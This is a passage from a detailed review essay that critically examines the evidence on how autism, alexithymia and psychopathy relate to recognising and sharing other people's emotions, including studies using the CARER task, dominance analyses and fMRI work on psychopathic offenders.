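When r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the reliability of the sharing gap is only 0.5. The more closely people's feelings follow their judgements of the target, the higher c becomes and the less reliably the gap distinguishes between those people.

The sharing gap does distinguish one group expected to share more than usual. *Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* (2024) reports a CARER experiment with 20 people who feel touch or pain in their own bodies when they see it happen to someone else, and 34 people who don't. After sad stories, the synaesthetes shared more of the targets' distress, with an average sharing gap of 0.26 points against 2.82 for the comparison group. But they used fewer sympathetic phrases when they recorded messages to the targets.

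These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of that experiment, which found no significant group differences in identification or affective empathy. If two groups' sharing gaps differ by 2.56 points, then under the equation at least one of the other scores must differ by 1.28 points or more. The use of different stories for the ratings may explain part of the discrepancy. The non-synaesthetic comparison group's sharing gap was also nearly twice the 1.49 points of Santiesteban and Bird's non-autistic group. That difference is more than three times the 0.40 points that separated autistic from non-autistic people.

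### Naming the emotion

CARER observers only had to say how calm or upset someone was. Santiesteban and Bird acknowledge that alexithymia might have more effect on a task that required people to name emotions.

McKenzie and colleagues used such a task with 29 autistic and 30 non-autistic people aged 16 to 25. Participants watched ten clips in which narrators described events that had made them angry, happy, sad or frightened, or that had aroused no emotion. After each clip, participants chose a word for the narrator's emotion and a word for their own. The researchers scored affective empathy by whether participants felt the narrator's emotion. Following Coll's proposal, they also checked whether participants felt the emotion they had attributed to the narrator.

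The autistic participants named the narrator's emotion correctly 78% of the time, compared with 84% for the non-autistic participants. They reported feeling the same emotion as the narrator 52% of the time, compared with 63% for the non-autistic participants. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference on Coll's measure. But the 11-point difference in affective empathy is about half a standard deviation, and an experiment of this size would detect a true difference that large slightly less than half the time.

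Participants also rated the strength of the narrator's emotion continuously during each clip. The autistic group's ratings followed the narrators' own ratings less closely for anger, but not for any other emotion. This comparison included only 22 of the autistic participants, because the other seven had seen an earlier set of clips. Keating and colleagues also found a difference only for anger, in their experiment with moving dots.

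In a study that asked for emotion words, alexithymia scores on the TAS-20 did not correlate significantly with affective empathy in either group. This is weak evidence against the alexithymia hypothesis, because a study of 29 people would detect a true correlation of −0.3 only about a third of the time.

### The empathy imbalance hypothesis

Smith proposed that autistic people identify emotions poorly but share them to excess. If so, autistic observers in CARER should have a larger identification error than other people and a smaller, or even negative, sharing gap. The retrospective ratings fit the prediction about identification but not the one about sharing, because the autistic group's sharing gap was, if anything, slightly larger.

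Smith also expects autistic people to become distressed. After each video, Santiesteban and Bird's observers recorded a short message to the target. Two researchers who did not know the experiment's design counted signs of distress, such as a breaking voice or tearful eyes. The autistic participants showed fewer of these signs than the others and used fewer sympathetic phrases, such as "I'm sorry to hear that".

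There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. The raters may have missed distress that autistic people express in unfamiliar ways. The experimenters also excluded anyone with a high depression score because the stories were upsetting, which may have removed some of the people most likely to be overwhelmed by another person's sadness.

Questionnaire results fit Smith's account better. McKenzie and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' meta-analysis of 51 studies, in which autistic people reported more personal distress than non-autistic people and scored higher on one questionnaire's scale for affective empathy, but reported less empathic concern. In experiments that measured affective empathy directly, however, the two groups performed about equally.

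Personal distress is also different from shared feeling, and it may have more to do with alexithymia than with autism. Among McKenzie's autistic participants, those with higher TAS-20 scores reported more personal distress (correlation 0.48). In Santiesteban and Bird's whole sample, personal distress rose with alexithymia (0.27) but was almost unrelated to autistic traits. Smith's overwhelmed listener may therefore describe alexithymic people, autistic or not, better than it describes autistic people in general.

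In the largest study of the imbalance, Shalev and colleagues analysed answers to the Empathy Quotient from 1,905 autistic and 3,009 non-autistic adults, scoring its cognitive and emotional items separately. They defined the imbalance by comparing the two scores on a common scale, and autistic people tended to score higher on emotional than on cognitive empathy. This imbalance helped predict who had an autism diagnosis, even after the researchers accounted for total empathy.

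But the autistic participants scored lower than the non-autistic participants on both emotional and cognitive empathy. Autistic women averaged 3.7 on the emotional items, against 6.6 for non-autistic women, and 1.5 on the cognitive items, against 6.5. The men showed the same pattern. The imbalance arose because the autistic participants' cognitive scores were very low. Shalev and colleagues note that many autistic people describe feeling too much empathy, and group averages can't rule out that some do. But the averages give little support to the idea that sharing emotions to excess is typical of autism.

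### The double empathy problem

Identification error depends on both the observer and the person being observed, so a large error may not be the observer's fault. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because their experiences of the world differ so much. He called this the double empathy problem. If he is right, psychologists have noticed only half of the problem, because they have usually asked autistic people to read non-autistic people.

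CARER is open to this objection. Santiesteban and Bird chose storytellers to represent the local community, so most of them were probably not autistic. The researchers describe the autistic group's difficulty as a failure to infer non-autistic people's mental states. The 1.58-point difference in identification might have been smaller, or reversed, if the storytellers had been autistic.

A full test would need autistic and non-autistic observers, each rating targets of both kinds. Let E(observer, target) be the average size of the identification error, with A for autistic and N for non-autistic. Milton's account predicts that

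E(A, N) + E(N, A) > E(A, A) + E(N, N).

If autistic observers were worse at reading everyone, or autistic targets were harder for everyone to read, the extra errors would add the same amount to both sides. Only a problem specific to reading across the two groups would make the left side larger.

In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) tested part of this prediction by showing 81 people from the general population clips of autistic and non-autistic narrators. The narrators described events that had made them angry, afraid, happy or sad, as well as a neutral event. Viewers did not know which narrators were autistic. They rated the strength of the narrator's emotion throughout each clip, then named that emotion and their own. They also marked on a body outline where they felt something and how strongly.

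Overall, the viewers followed autistic narrators' emotions less accurately than non-autistic narrators'. For happy events, their ratings correlated with the narrator's own at an average of 0.78 when the narrator was autistic and 0.87 when the narrator was not. For sad events, the averages were 0.86 and 0.91. The difference was not significant for anger, fear or the neutral events.

In this experiment, non-autistic viewers were equally good at naming the emotions of autistic and non-autistic narrators, and equally likely to report feeling the same emotion. They reported stronger bodily sensations when autistic narrators described anger or fear, although the averages were below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. They had some trouble following how autistic narrators' feelings rose and fell, but showed no sign of sharing them less.

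Although the study had 81 viewers, its evidence is limited by the small number of clips. There were ten, one for each of five kinds of event from each kind of narrator, so each comparison was between a single clip of an autistic person and a single clip of a non-autistic one. The result for happiness could reflect how those two people told their stories. Cheang and colleagues also did not measure the narrators' alexithymia, though they cite research in which observers found alexithymic people's spontaneous expressions harder to read. Alexithymia could therefore make people harder to read, in addition to any difficulty it might cause them in reading others.

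The study had no group of autistic observers, so it can't show whether autistic people would have done better with the autistic narrators, though viewers with more autistic traits did not. In an earlier experiment that Cheang and colleagues review, non-autistic people were worse at recognising autistic people's emotions from photographs of their faces, but autistic people were equally bad at it. This suggests that some autistic expressions are hard for everyone to read, which is different from a mismatch between two groups. Milton's account remains a good reason to doubt that CARER measured a general deficit in autistic observers, but these experiments do not establish that his account is correct.

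### When the observer's own rating is wrong

Measuring identification and sharing separately still requires asking people what they feel. Santiesteban and Bird criticise empathy questionnaires partly because autistic people so often hear that they lack empathy. An autistic person who reports normal empathy is implying that the professionals, or perhaps the diagnosis, are wrong. Rating one's feelings about a particular story probably invites less of this bias than rating oneself in general, but S is still a self-report, and people with alexithymia have difficulty reporting their feelings.

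If F is what the observer really feels, then

O − S = (O − F) + (F − S).

The sharing gap that CARER records is the true sharing gap plus the observer's error in reporting his own state. Suppose two people both rate a target's distress at 8 and their own at 3. One really feels 3, but the other feels 7, with a tight chest and a racing heart, and doesn't recognise most of this as distress. CARER gives both a sharing gap of 5, although the second person's true gap is only 1. The error can also make the gap too small. If a third person feels nothing but reports 7 out of politeness, CARER will count him as sharing almost fully.

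This problem affects claims about alexithymia more than claims about autism. If people with higher TAS-20 scores under-report their feelings, adjusting for those scores removes much of the resulting bias from a comparison between autistic and non-autistic groups. But it also removes any real effect of alexithymia on sharing, which the ratings can't distinguish from under-reporting. In Santiesteban and Bird's sample, people with more alexithymia tended to have wider retrospective sharing gaps (a correlation of 0.28). They may have shared less emotion, or shared as much as others but noticed less of it.

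The relationship was the opposite in the synaesthesia experiment, where people with more alexithymia had smaller live sharing gaps (a correlation of −0.42). The synaesthetes had both higher TAS-20 scores and smaller sharing gaps than the comparison group, so the correlation may only reflect this group difference. T is also a self-report, so if a target misjudged her own distress, an observer who read her correctly would score worse than one who made the same mistake.

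Santiesteban and Bird suggest adding measures of heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity, which could reveal a reaction in someone who reports none. But a faster heartbeat can accompany sadness, fear or irritation, and there is no agreed way to convert it into points on a scale from calm to upset. A faster heartbeat could show that an observer who rated himself at 3 had reacted strongly, but not that he had felt the target's sadness.

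## How much autism explains once alexithymia is counted

Much of the support for the alexithymia hypothesis comes from experiments with a few dozen people, often in groups matched for alexithymia. The most direct challenge is *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia*, by Shah, Livingston and colleagues (2019). Punit Shah had worked with Bird on the heartbeat-counting study, which seemed to support the hypothesis. Three years later, he and different colleagues argued that matched groups were a poor basis for the hypothesis, and reported that autistic traits predicted empathy better than alexithymia did in two larger samples.

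### The objection to matching

Alexithymia is much more common in autistic people, so researchers who want matched groups have to recruit unusually many alexithymic people who are not autistic, unusually few alexithymic people who are autistic, or both. Bird and colleagues did this when they selected men for their scanner experiment by TAS-20 score. Shah and colleagues object that neither group then represents its population, so the results may not apply to autistic and non-autistic people in general. They add that such groups are usually too small to show whether autism has an effect of its own.

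Researchers match autistic and non-autistic groups on alexithymia to isolate the cause of the gap in empathy between them. The objection that matched groups are unrepresentative would be decisive if the aim were to find out how empathic autistic people are on average. Representative groups show how large the gap is, but not where it comes from. Shah's own regressions, which hold alexithymia constant, have the same aim as matching.

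Matching still has a weakness that this defence doesn't address. People selected for one unusual trait may have others. A non-autistic man might score 70 on the TAS-20 because he is depressed, and depression might also lower his empathy in ways unrelated to alexithymia. Enough people like him in the comparison group could hide a real effect of autism.

Measurement error has the opposite effect. Suppose autistic people average 60 on the TAS-20 and other people 45, and that 90% of the variation in scores is genuine. Some non-autistic people will score 60 by chance, so the true average for non-autistic people who score 60 is 45 + 0.9 × 15, or 58.5. For autistic people who score 60, it is 60. The "matched" autistic group is still slightly more alexithymic, which would make autism look harmful when it isn't. Small samples can explain why some matched studies found no effect of autism, but this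 error can't.

### Dividing the credit between two traits

Shah and colleagues recruited 306 adults online, aged 18 to 85, without selecting for autism. Each completed three questionnaires: the TAS-20, a 28-item version of the Autism Spectrum Quotient, and the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, which has separate scales for cognitive and affective empathy. Another 354 people then completed the same questionnaires.

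Autistic traits and alexithymia correlated at 0.46, so some of the variation in empathy could be credited to either. An ordinary regression coefficient reflects what a trait adds to the others and leaves the shared part unassigned. Dominance analysis divides it up. The correlations in the paper are enough to show how this works with two traits and overall empathy:

1. Autistic traits alone explain 21.2% of the variation, and alexithymia then adds 4.0%.
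2. Alexithymia alone explains 15.2%, and autistic traits then add 10.0%.
3. The average contribution is 15.6% for autistic traits and 9.6% for alexithymia. Together these make 25.2%, which is what the two traits explain jointly.

With p predictors, the analyst repeats this for every possible combination. The weight of predictor x is

(1/p) Σₖ mean[R²(S + x) − R²(S)],

where R² is the proportion of variation explained, S is a set of k other predictors, and k runs from 0 to p − 1. Shah and colleagues included sex in every model. When they predicted one kind of empathy, they included the other kind too. They also resampled their data 1,000 times to see how often autistic traits would come out ahead.

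| Empathy score | Weight of autistic traits | Weight of alexithymia | Resamples with autistic traits ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.147 | 0.084 | 90.5% |
| Cognitive | 0.143 | 0.053 | 75.1% |
| Affective | 0.025 | 0.014 | 79.6% |

The 0.053 is almost certainly a misprint. The weights in a model must add up to the total the model explains. For cognitive empathy that total was 0.47, but the four printed weights add up to only 0.41. The published correlations imply a weight of about 0.11 for alexithymia. In the second sample, the weights for cognitive empathy were 0.16 for autistic traits and 0.11 for alexithymia. Autistic traits therefore had more weight than alexithymia in both samples, but not nearly three times as much.

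Even a modest lead for autistic traits over alexithymia is a problem for the alexithymia hypothesis. If alexithymia were the only cause, autistic traits would still get a small weight because the two are correlated. For example, if alexithymia explained 25% of the variation in empathy, autistic traits had no effect of their own, and the correlation between them was 0.46, the weights would be about 0.22 for alexithymia and 0.03 for autistic traits. Shah's results for overall and cognitive empathy are very different from this.

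However, these results may partly reflect the wording of the questionnaires. The Autism Spectrum Quotient includes an item on whether people find it easy to tell what someone is thinking or feeling from their face. This item concerns cognitive empathy, so answers to it should predict scores on a cognitive empathy scale. The TAS-20 items are mainly about one's own feelings and lack this overlap.

### Why a negative correlation turned positive

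The results for affective empathy seem to contradict each other. People with more alexithymia reported slightly less affective empathy (a correlation of −0.19), but the coefficient for alexithymia was positive (0.13) in a regression that included sex, autistic traits and cognitive empathy.

The change of sign comes from what the regression holds constant. Alexithymia correlated at −0.44 with cognitive empathy, which correlated at 0.51 with affective empathy. If that were the only connection between alexithymia and affective empathy, their correlation would be −0.44 × 0.51, or −0.22. The actual figure is a little closer to zero. Among people with equal cognitive empathy, then, those with more alexithymia reported slightly *more* affective empathy:

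[−0.19 − (0.51 × −0.44)] ÷ (1 − 0.44²) = 0.04.

Including autistic traits raises this only to 0.05. Most of the remaining increase comes from sex. Men in the sample had more alexithymia and reported less empathy than women, so part of the original negative correlation was due to sex differences.

The coefficient of 0.13 means that when two people are of the same sex, have equal autistic traits and think themselves equally good at reading others, the more alexithymic one tends to report feeling more of what others feel. This does not show that alexithymia increases affective empathy. If alexithymia makes people misread others, and people can't match an emotion they have missed, then holding cognitive empathy constant removes that harm from the estimate. The coefficient is closer to a measure of affect sharing, but a rough one, because it adjusts for how people rate their general ability to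 read others, not for what they thought a particular person felt.

Some of the extra feeling may also be distress. The affective scale includes items about getting nervous when other people are nervous, and alexithymic people tend to report more personal distress. In both samples, the positive relationship appeared only in men (0.24 and 0.20, compared with −0.02 and −0.05 in women). The relationship between autistic traits and empathy did not differ reliably by sex. *The Moderating Effect of Sex on Autistic Trait Emotional Intelligence* (Cargill, Lerner and Kang, 2024) also found no sex difference in this relationship among autistic and non-autistic adults.

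In Shah's second sample, the overall coefficient for alexithymia fell to 0.07 and was not significant, while the coefficient for autistic traits rose from about zero to 0.12. Shah and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither trait reliably predicts affective empathy. Their claim that autistic traits are the better predictor of *higher* affective empathy is less well supported, because dominance weights don't show the direction of an effect. Almost all of the 0.025 weight for autistic traits comes from models without cognitive empathy, in which people with more autistic traits reported less affective empathy.

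### People referred for an autism diagnosis

Shah's participants rated their own empathy, and few of them are likely to have been autistic. In *Autism traits outweigh alexithymia traits in the explanation of mentalising performance*, Falter-Wagner, Bloch and colleagues (2022) used a performance test (a 24-picture version of the Eyes Test) and a clinical sample. They analysed the records of 400 adults whom doctors had referred to an autism clinic in Cologne. Clinicians had diagnosed autism in 281 and ruled it out in 119.

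Among people with a diagnosis, autistic traits had a weight of 0.088, and the three parts of the TAS-20 had a combined weight of 0.025. Autistic traits clearly improved a model that already contained alexithymia, but alexithymia added nothing to one that already contained autistic traits. Among people without a diagnosis, the weights were about equal (0.059 and 0.068), and neither trait significantly improved a model that already contained the other.

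Whether this result counts against the alexithymia hypothesis depends on what the Eyes Test measures. If it measures emotion recognition, as Oakley and colleagues concluded, alexithymia should have had the larger weight in the autistic group. If it measures theory of mind, as its designers intended, the result is consistent with the hypothesis.

Shah's objection to matching does not apply to another comparison in the clinic's records. People with and without an autism diagnosis had almost the same average TAS-20 score (64.6 and 65.8), although nobody had selected them for it. Their Eyes Test scores were also close, at 15.1 and 15.8 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So among equally alexithymic people, an autism diagnosis made little difference to Eyes Test scores. But the groups also reported nearly equal autistic traits, which would explain the similar Eyes Test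 scores just as well.

### Who fills in the questionnaire

Speyer and colleagues studied 59 children aged 8 to 12, five of them autistic. The children and their parents both rated the child's empathy and alexithymia, but only the parents rated autistic traits. The children also looked at pictures of people whose faces were blank and said how each person would feel and why. When they combined the three measures of empathy, Speyer and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.42 for alexithymia and −0.33 for autistic traits, and only alexithymia survived correction for multiple tests. They took this as support for the hypothesis.

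Taken separately, the three empathy measures gave different results. Autistic traits predicted parent-rated empathy more strongly than parent-rated alexithymia did (−0.54 against −0.36). When the model used the children's own alexithymia ratings instead, the coefficient for autistic traits grew to −0.77 and the one for alexithymia was not significant. Only alexithymia predicted children's ratings of their own empathy, and that effect was not significant after correction. Neither trait significantly predicted performance on the picture task when both were in the model.

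Parents' and children's ratings of alexithymia barely correlated (0.05), so their average does not measure one well-defined trait. A parent who thinks of a child as distant may rate that child high on autistic traits and low on empathy, which could make the two look more strongly related than they are.

The order in which researchers add traits to a model also matters. On the picture task, autistic traits were significant when Speyer and colleagues added them before alexithymia. When they added alexithymia first in another analysis, alexithymia was significant and autistic traits were not. The overlap between the two traits was counted toward whichever was added first, a problem that dominance analysis is designed to prevent.

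Raman and colleagues had a better sample for the purpose, with 56 autistic and 54 non-autistic children aged 8 to 17. The children rated their own alexithymia and empathy, and matched photographs of faces that showed the same emotion. After adjustment for age, sex and IQ, the autistic children were worse at matching emotions and reported less perspective taking and more personal distress. After further adjustment for alexithymia, only the difference in matching emotions remained significant, with diagnosis explaining an extra 3.9% of the variation in scores. The task required no emotion words, so a poor emotional vocabulary is unlikely to explain this difference.

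Raman and colleagues overstated their findings when they concluded that alexithymia mattered for perspective taking and diagnosis did not. With alexithymia held constant, the autistic children still scored 1.7 points lower, compared with a raw difference of 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 4.0 points lower to 0.6 higher. If diagnosis explains the extra 1.6% of variation that they estimated, a study of 110 children would detect this only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 children.

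The case for alexithymia as the explanation is stronger for personal distress, where alexithymia was a strong predictor and diagnosis added only 0.5%. Butera and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had reported in 2022 that alexithymia helped predict both personal distress and empathic concern beyond what diagnosis explained. They did not look at cognitive empathy.

Raman and colleagues also tried to repeat Shah's analysis, using parents' ratings of autistic traits. These ratings explained only an additional 0.7% of the variance in cognitive empathy. But the researchers entered them into the model after alexithymia, so any variance that both could explain had already been counted under alexithymia. The children also supplied both the alexithymia and the empathy scores, while their parents supplied the autism ratings. In Shah's samples, the same person supplied all three.

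### How much alexithymia carries

Two studies from 2026 used questionnaires in larger samples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, surveyed 713 Chinese university students. Students with more autistic traits reported more personal distress and slightly less empathic concern. Difficulty identifying feelings accounted for just over a third of the link with distress. Alexithymia accounted for almost none of the link with concern, as the coefficient for autistic traits was −0.11 before adjusting for alexithymia and −0.10 after.

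Wang and colleagues present these results as support for the alexithymia hypothesis, but in both cases most of the link with autistic traits remained. Their measure of autistic traits was rather unreliable (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.65), which would tend to make the remaining link look weaker than it is. Because the students answered everything at one time, the data can't show that alexithymia causes the distress, since frequent distress could equally make feelings harder to identify.

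Shek, Lui and colleagues (2026), in *A Network Analysis of Alexithymia, Interoception, Empathy, Self‐Awareness and Psychopathological Symptoms*, gave questionnaires to 208 people in Hong Kong aged 15 to 25 who were diagnosed with autism. They estimated the link between each pair of measures while holding the others constant. Cognitive empathy had a link of −0.14 with autistic traits and −0.11 with difficulty identifying feelings, so the two links were about equally strong.

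Shek and colleagues nevertheless concluded that alexithymia probably influences social and emotional difficulties more than autistic traits do. They relied on expected influence, the sum of a variable's links to everything else in the network. Difficulty describing feelings had the highest value, 0.854. However, its links to depression, anxiety and difficulty identifying feelings, which is another part of the same questionnaire, already add up to 0.856. Its high score therefore provides almost no information about empathy.

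Other studies have also failed to find the pattern the hypothesis predicts. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* (2024) reports that result in a sample of adolescents chosen to include many with marked autistic traits. *Neural Heterogeneity Underlying Behavioral Equivalence* (2026) cites studies by Vilas and colleagues and by Ziermans and colleagues in which autistic traits still predicted lower empathy after adjustment for alexithymia.

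### Imagining another person's situation

Kimmig, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, came closer to measuring shared feeling. Their Textual Empathy Test, like the arrows in Bird's scanner experiment, did not require participants to read faces. Instead, 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults read 30 short descriptions of emotional events, such as hearing of the death of someone they had liked. They imagined each event happening to themselves, to someone close and to a stranger. When they imagined it happening to someone else, they rated both how that person would feel and how they themselves felt, from very negative to very positive.

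The autistic group scored lower on both cognitive and affective empathy, for both close people and strangers. They also differed more from the norm in how they expected to feel if the events happened to them. When Kimmig and colleagues accounted for this, the group differences in empathy shrank by about two-thirds and were no longer significant.

The alexithymia hypothesis would predict this difference, since it holds that having weak or indistinct feelings of one's own reduces empathy for others. But Kimmig and colleagues did not measure alexithymia, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether it or depression caused the difference.

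The researchers' scoring method makes the result harder to interpret. Each score is in effect the correlation between a participant's 30 ratings and the average ratings of 82 other people, not selected for autism, who had imagined the events happening to themselves. A participant who felt everything at half the usual strength but in the usual pattern would get a perfect score, and someone with strong but unconventional reactions would get a low one. When the researchers used a measure that does reflect strength and took the autistic group's own reactions as the norm, the groups did not differ significantly. The main result may therefore reflect a different pattern of reactions in autistic people rather than weaker reactions.

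### Where the conflicts come from

| Study | Participants | Measure of empathy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 306 and 354 adults from the general population | self-report | autistic traits ahead for overall and cognitive empathy; neither reliable for affective |
| Falter-Wagner and colleagues | 400 adults referred for diagnosis, 281 autistic | Eyes Test | autistic traits ahead in the autistic group; about equal in the others |
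| Speyer and colleagues | 59 children, 5 autistic | self-report, parent report, picture task | depends on the measure and on who supplied the ratings |
| Raman and colleagues | 110 children, 56 autistic | self-report, matching faces | diagnosis and alexithymia both predict matching; alexithymia predicts distress |
| Butera and colleagues | autistic and non-autistic children | self-report | alexithymia predicts distress and concern beyond diagnosis |
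| Kimmig and colleagues | 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults | ratings of described events | autistic group lower on both kinds; alexithymia not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | 713 students | self-report | alexithymia carries over a third of the link with distress, little of the link with concern |
| Shek and colleagues | 208 autistic young people | self-report | similar small links with cognitive empathy |

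Several of these conflicts are only apparent. Alexithymia is best at predicting personal distress, which many researchers count as affective empathy although it is neither recognition nor sharing, while autistic traits are best at predicting cognitive empathy. Shah's positive coefficient for affective empathy does not contradict the negative correlations found in other studies, because a regression coefficient and a correlation measure different things. The disagreement between Shah and Raman about cognitive empathy could come from the order in which the predictors were entered and from who rated the children's autistic traits.

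Differences between samples are harder to dismiss. Shah and Wang studied autistic traits in people who mostly had no diagnosis, and psychologists still disagree about whether autism is the far end of the variation in those traits or something distinct. In Falter-Wagner's data, the balance between autistic traits and alexithymia differed between people with and without a diagnosis, even though their average scores were similar.

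The finding that holds up best against these explanations is that autism has some connection with recognising emotions that alexithymia does not account for. It appeared in Raman's face-matching task with diagnosed children and in Falter-Wagner's much larger adult sample, and neither result relied on people rating their own empathy. Keating's result for angry faces also supports it. This is evidence against Bird and Cook's original claim that alexithymia explains all the emotional difficulties of autistic people. Santiesteban and Bird's later version can explain some of this evidence, because it allows autism to affect theory of mind, but matching one face to another should require little theory of mind.

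No one has tested the claim about affect sharing in a comparable way. The CARER task compares what participants feel with what they think the other person feels, but none of these researchers made that comparison. Kimmig and colleagues collected both ratings for every event but scored each against the outside norm. Comparing the two ratings directly, in a larger group that had also taken the TAS-20, would show whether autistic people share less of the emotion they attribute to others when alexithymia is held constant.

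## People who recognise emotions without sharing them

People with high alexithymia often have trouble both recognising and sharing emotions, so they are a poor example of someone who knows exactly what a friend feels but feels none of it. Few of the people usually suggested instead fit that description as well as their reputation implies. The usual example is the psychopath, who supposedly reads people well enough to charm and deceive them but is unmoved by their distress. Other candidates are patients with certain brain injuries and people born unable to feel pain.

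### Blair's account of psychopathy

Blair (2005), in *Responding to the emotions of others*, divided empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is theory of mind, motor empathy is the tendency to copy other people's expressions and movements, and emotional empathy is a response to their displays of emotion. Blair argued that psychopathy impairs only emotional empathy, while autism impairs theory of mind and motor empathy but may leave emotional empathy intact.

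The account depends on how children learn from other people's distress. Blair suggests that a frightened or sad face normally works as a mild punishment. A child who hits another and sees tears feels bad, and the amygdala links hitting with that feeling. If the amygdala responds weakly, the child sees the tears but doesn't learn to avoid causing them. This could explain why positive parenting, which includes drawing a child's attention to a victim's distress, reduces antisocial behaviour in most children but had no significant effect on children with psychopathic tendencies.

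Three of the four studies of theory of mind that Blair reviewed found no impairment in psychopathy, and the fourth used an unusual rating scale. Psychopathic adults, and children with psychopathic tendencies, had weaker skin conductance responses to sad expressions. This looks only partly like recognition without sharing, because psychopathic people were worse at recognising fear in all but one of the studies that tested recognition of expressions. The children were worse at recognising sadness too, but neither group had trouble with anger, happiness or surprise. So a psychopathic person may know what a victim believes, yet fail to respond to the victim's fear partly because he hasn't noticed it.

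Later studies disagree about how general the recognition problem is. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* reports that prisoners' scores on the Eyes Test were almost unrelated to their psychopathy scores (a correlation of 0.09). However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* notes that in the two meta-analyses that found a deficit in cognitive empathy, the deficit in affective empathy was only slightly larger.

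Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled studies of people without a clinical condition and found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathic traits and affective empathy. The traits would therefore account for about 12% of the variation in affective empathy. Even this figure may be too high, because both scores came from questionnaires. Someone who says he doesn't care about other people's feelings will score high on callousness and low on empathy for the same reason.

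Alexithymia may explain some of the low empathy in psychopathy, but probably not in the callous, manipulative people who best fit the popular image of a psychopath. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* found that alexithymia statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathic traits and low empathy, both in 315 people from the community and in 50 patients at a forensic hospital. But alexithymia is more strongly related to the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy than to the callous, manipulative side. Valdespino and colleagues describe the same pattern.

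### Asking offenders to empathise

In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested whether psychopathic offenders can respond to other people's feelings when they try to. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men watching short films of interactions between two hands, such as one stroking, hitting or pushing away the other. The men first watched without special instructions, then watched again while trying to feel what one of the people in the film was feeling. Finally, an experimenter did similar things to the men's own hands to find out which brain regions responded when they experienced the interactions themselves.

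During the first viewing, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the other men. When the experimenters asked the men to empathise, the difference became much smaller. The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* quotes Keysers as telling BBC News that psychopathic people "have a switch to turn it on and off" and that it seems to be off by default.

Most earlier experiments could not have revealed this. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that experimenters had usually shown offenders upsetting pictures and recorded whatever response occurred. A weak response might mean that offenders can't respond, that they are attending to something else, or that they see no reason to respond. When the study's researchers asked offenders to increase their emotional response to unpleasant pictures, activity in the insula and other regions rose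 even in the most psychopathic group.

In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners as they looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. The prisoners imagined this happening either to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined themselves in pain, the 37 most psychopathic prisoners had a stronger response in the anterior insula than the least psychopathic ones. When they imagined someone else in pain, the most psychopathic prisoners had a weaker response in both the anterior insula and the amygdala.

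The two experiments gave different instructions, which may explain the conflict. Meffert's team asked the men to feel *with* a person. Decety's team told prisoners to imagine that the situation was "happening to someone else", which they could do without trying to feel anything. The comparison groups also differed, since Decety's team compared psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners. The correlation between the insula response to another's pain and the emotional and interpersonal side of psychopathy was a modest −0.27, so these traits explained about 7% of the variation in that response.

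Decety and colleagues also found more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, when the most psychopathic prisoners imagined another person in pain. They suggest that these prisoners may have enjoyed imagining this. This is another reverse inference, and the prisoners did not report what they felt.

Even when they aren't told to empathise, psychopathic offenders don't always respond weakly. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that their insula responded more strongly to violent scenes than other people's did. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, offenders had weaker responses than controls to emotional faces and voices, except to crying sounds, in regions that control movement and register touch. Part of the inconsistency may come from treating psychopathy as one trait.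 *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes a study in which callous and manipulative traits were associated with a weaker insula response to imagined pain in others, while an antisocial lifestyle was associated with more brain activity.

Psychopathic people therefore probably have some capacity to share emotions, but they seem not to do it spontaneously. If they had no such capacity, asking them to empathise should have made no difference. In the Self to Other Model, this would mean that their affective representation system works, but another person's distress does not normally activate it.

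*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation of Meffert's results somewhat speculative because the evidence for the recovery comes mainly from brain scans. A man who tries to feel what someone feels when their hand is struck may simply imagine a blow to his own hand. Decety's prisoners responded strongly when they did that, so the recovery could reflect attention to their own imagined pain, without any interest in the other person.

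### Injuries to the frontal lobes

If damage to one part of the brain impairs recognising emotions but not sharing them, and damage to another part does the reverse, neither ability depends entirely on the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In *Two systems for empathy*, Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009) reported one between what they called cognitive and emotional empathy.

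The study included 30 patients, most of whom had suffered head injuries, and 34 healthy people. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the frontal lobes, and 11 had damage outside the frontal lobes.

All of them completed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. The researchers measured cognitive empathy by averaging its scales for perspective taking and for imagining oneself as a fictional character, and emotional empathy by averaging its scales for empathic concern and personal distress. Participants also chose which of two words described the emotion in each of 52 photographs of eyes. In a test of theory of mind, they read stories in which one person moves an object while another secretly watches, and said what the first person thinks the second one knows.

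| Site of damage | Cognitive empathy (questionnaire) | Theory of mind | Emotional empathy (questionnaire) | Recognising emotions in eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | lower | lower | normal | normal |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | normal | normal | lower | lower |
| Outside the frontal lobes | normal | normal | normal | normal |

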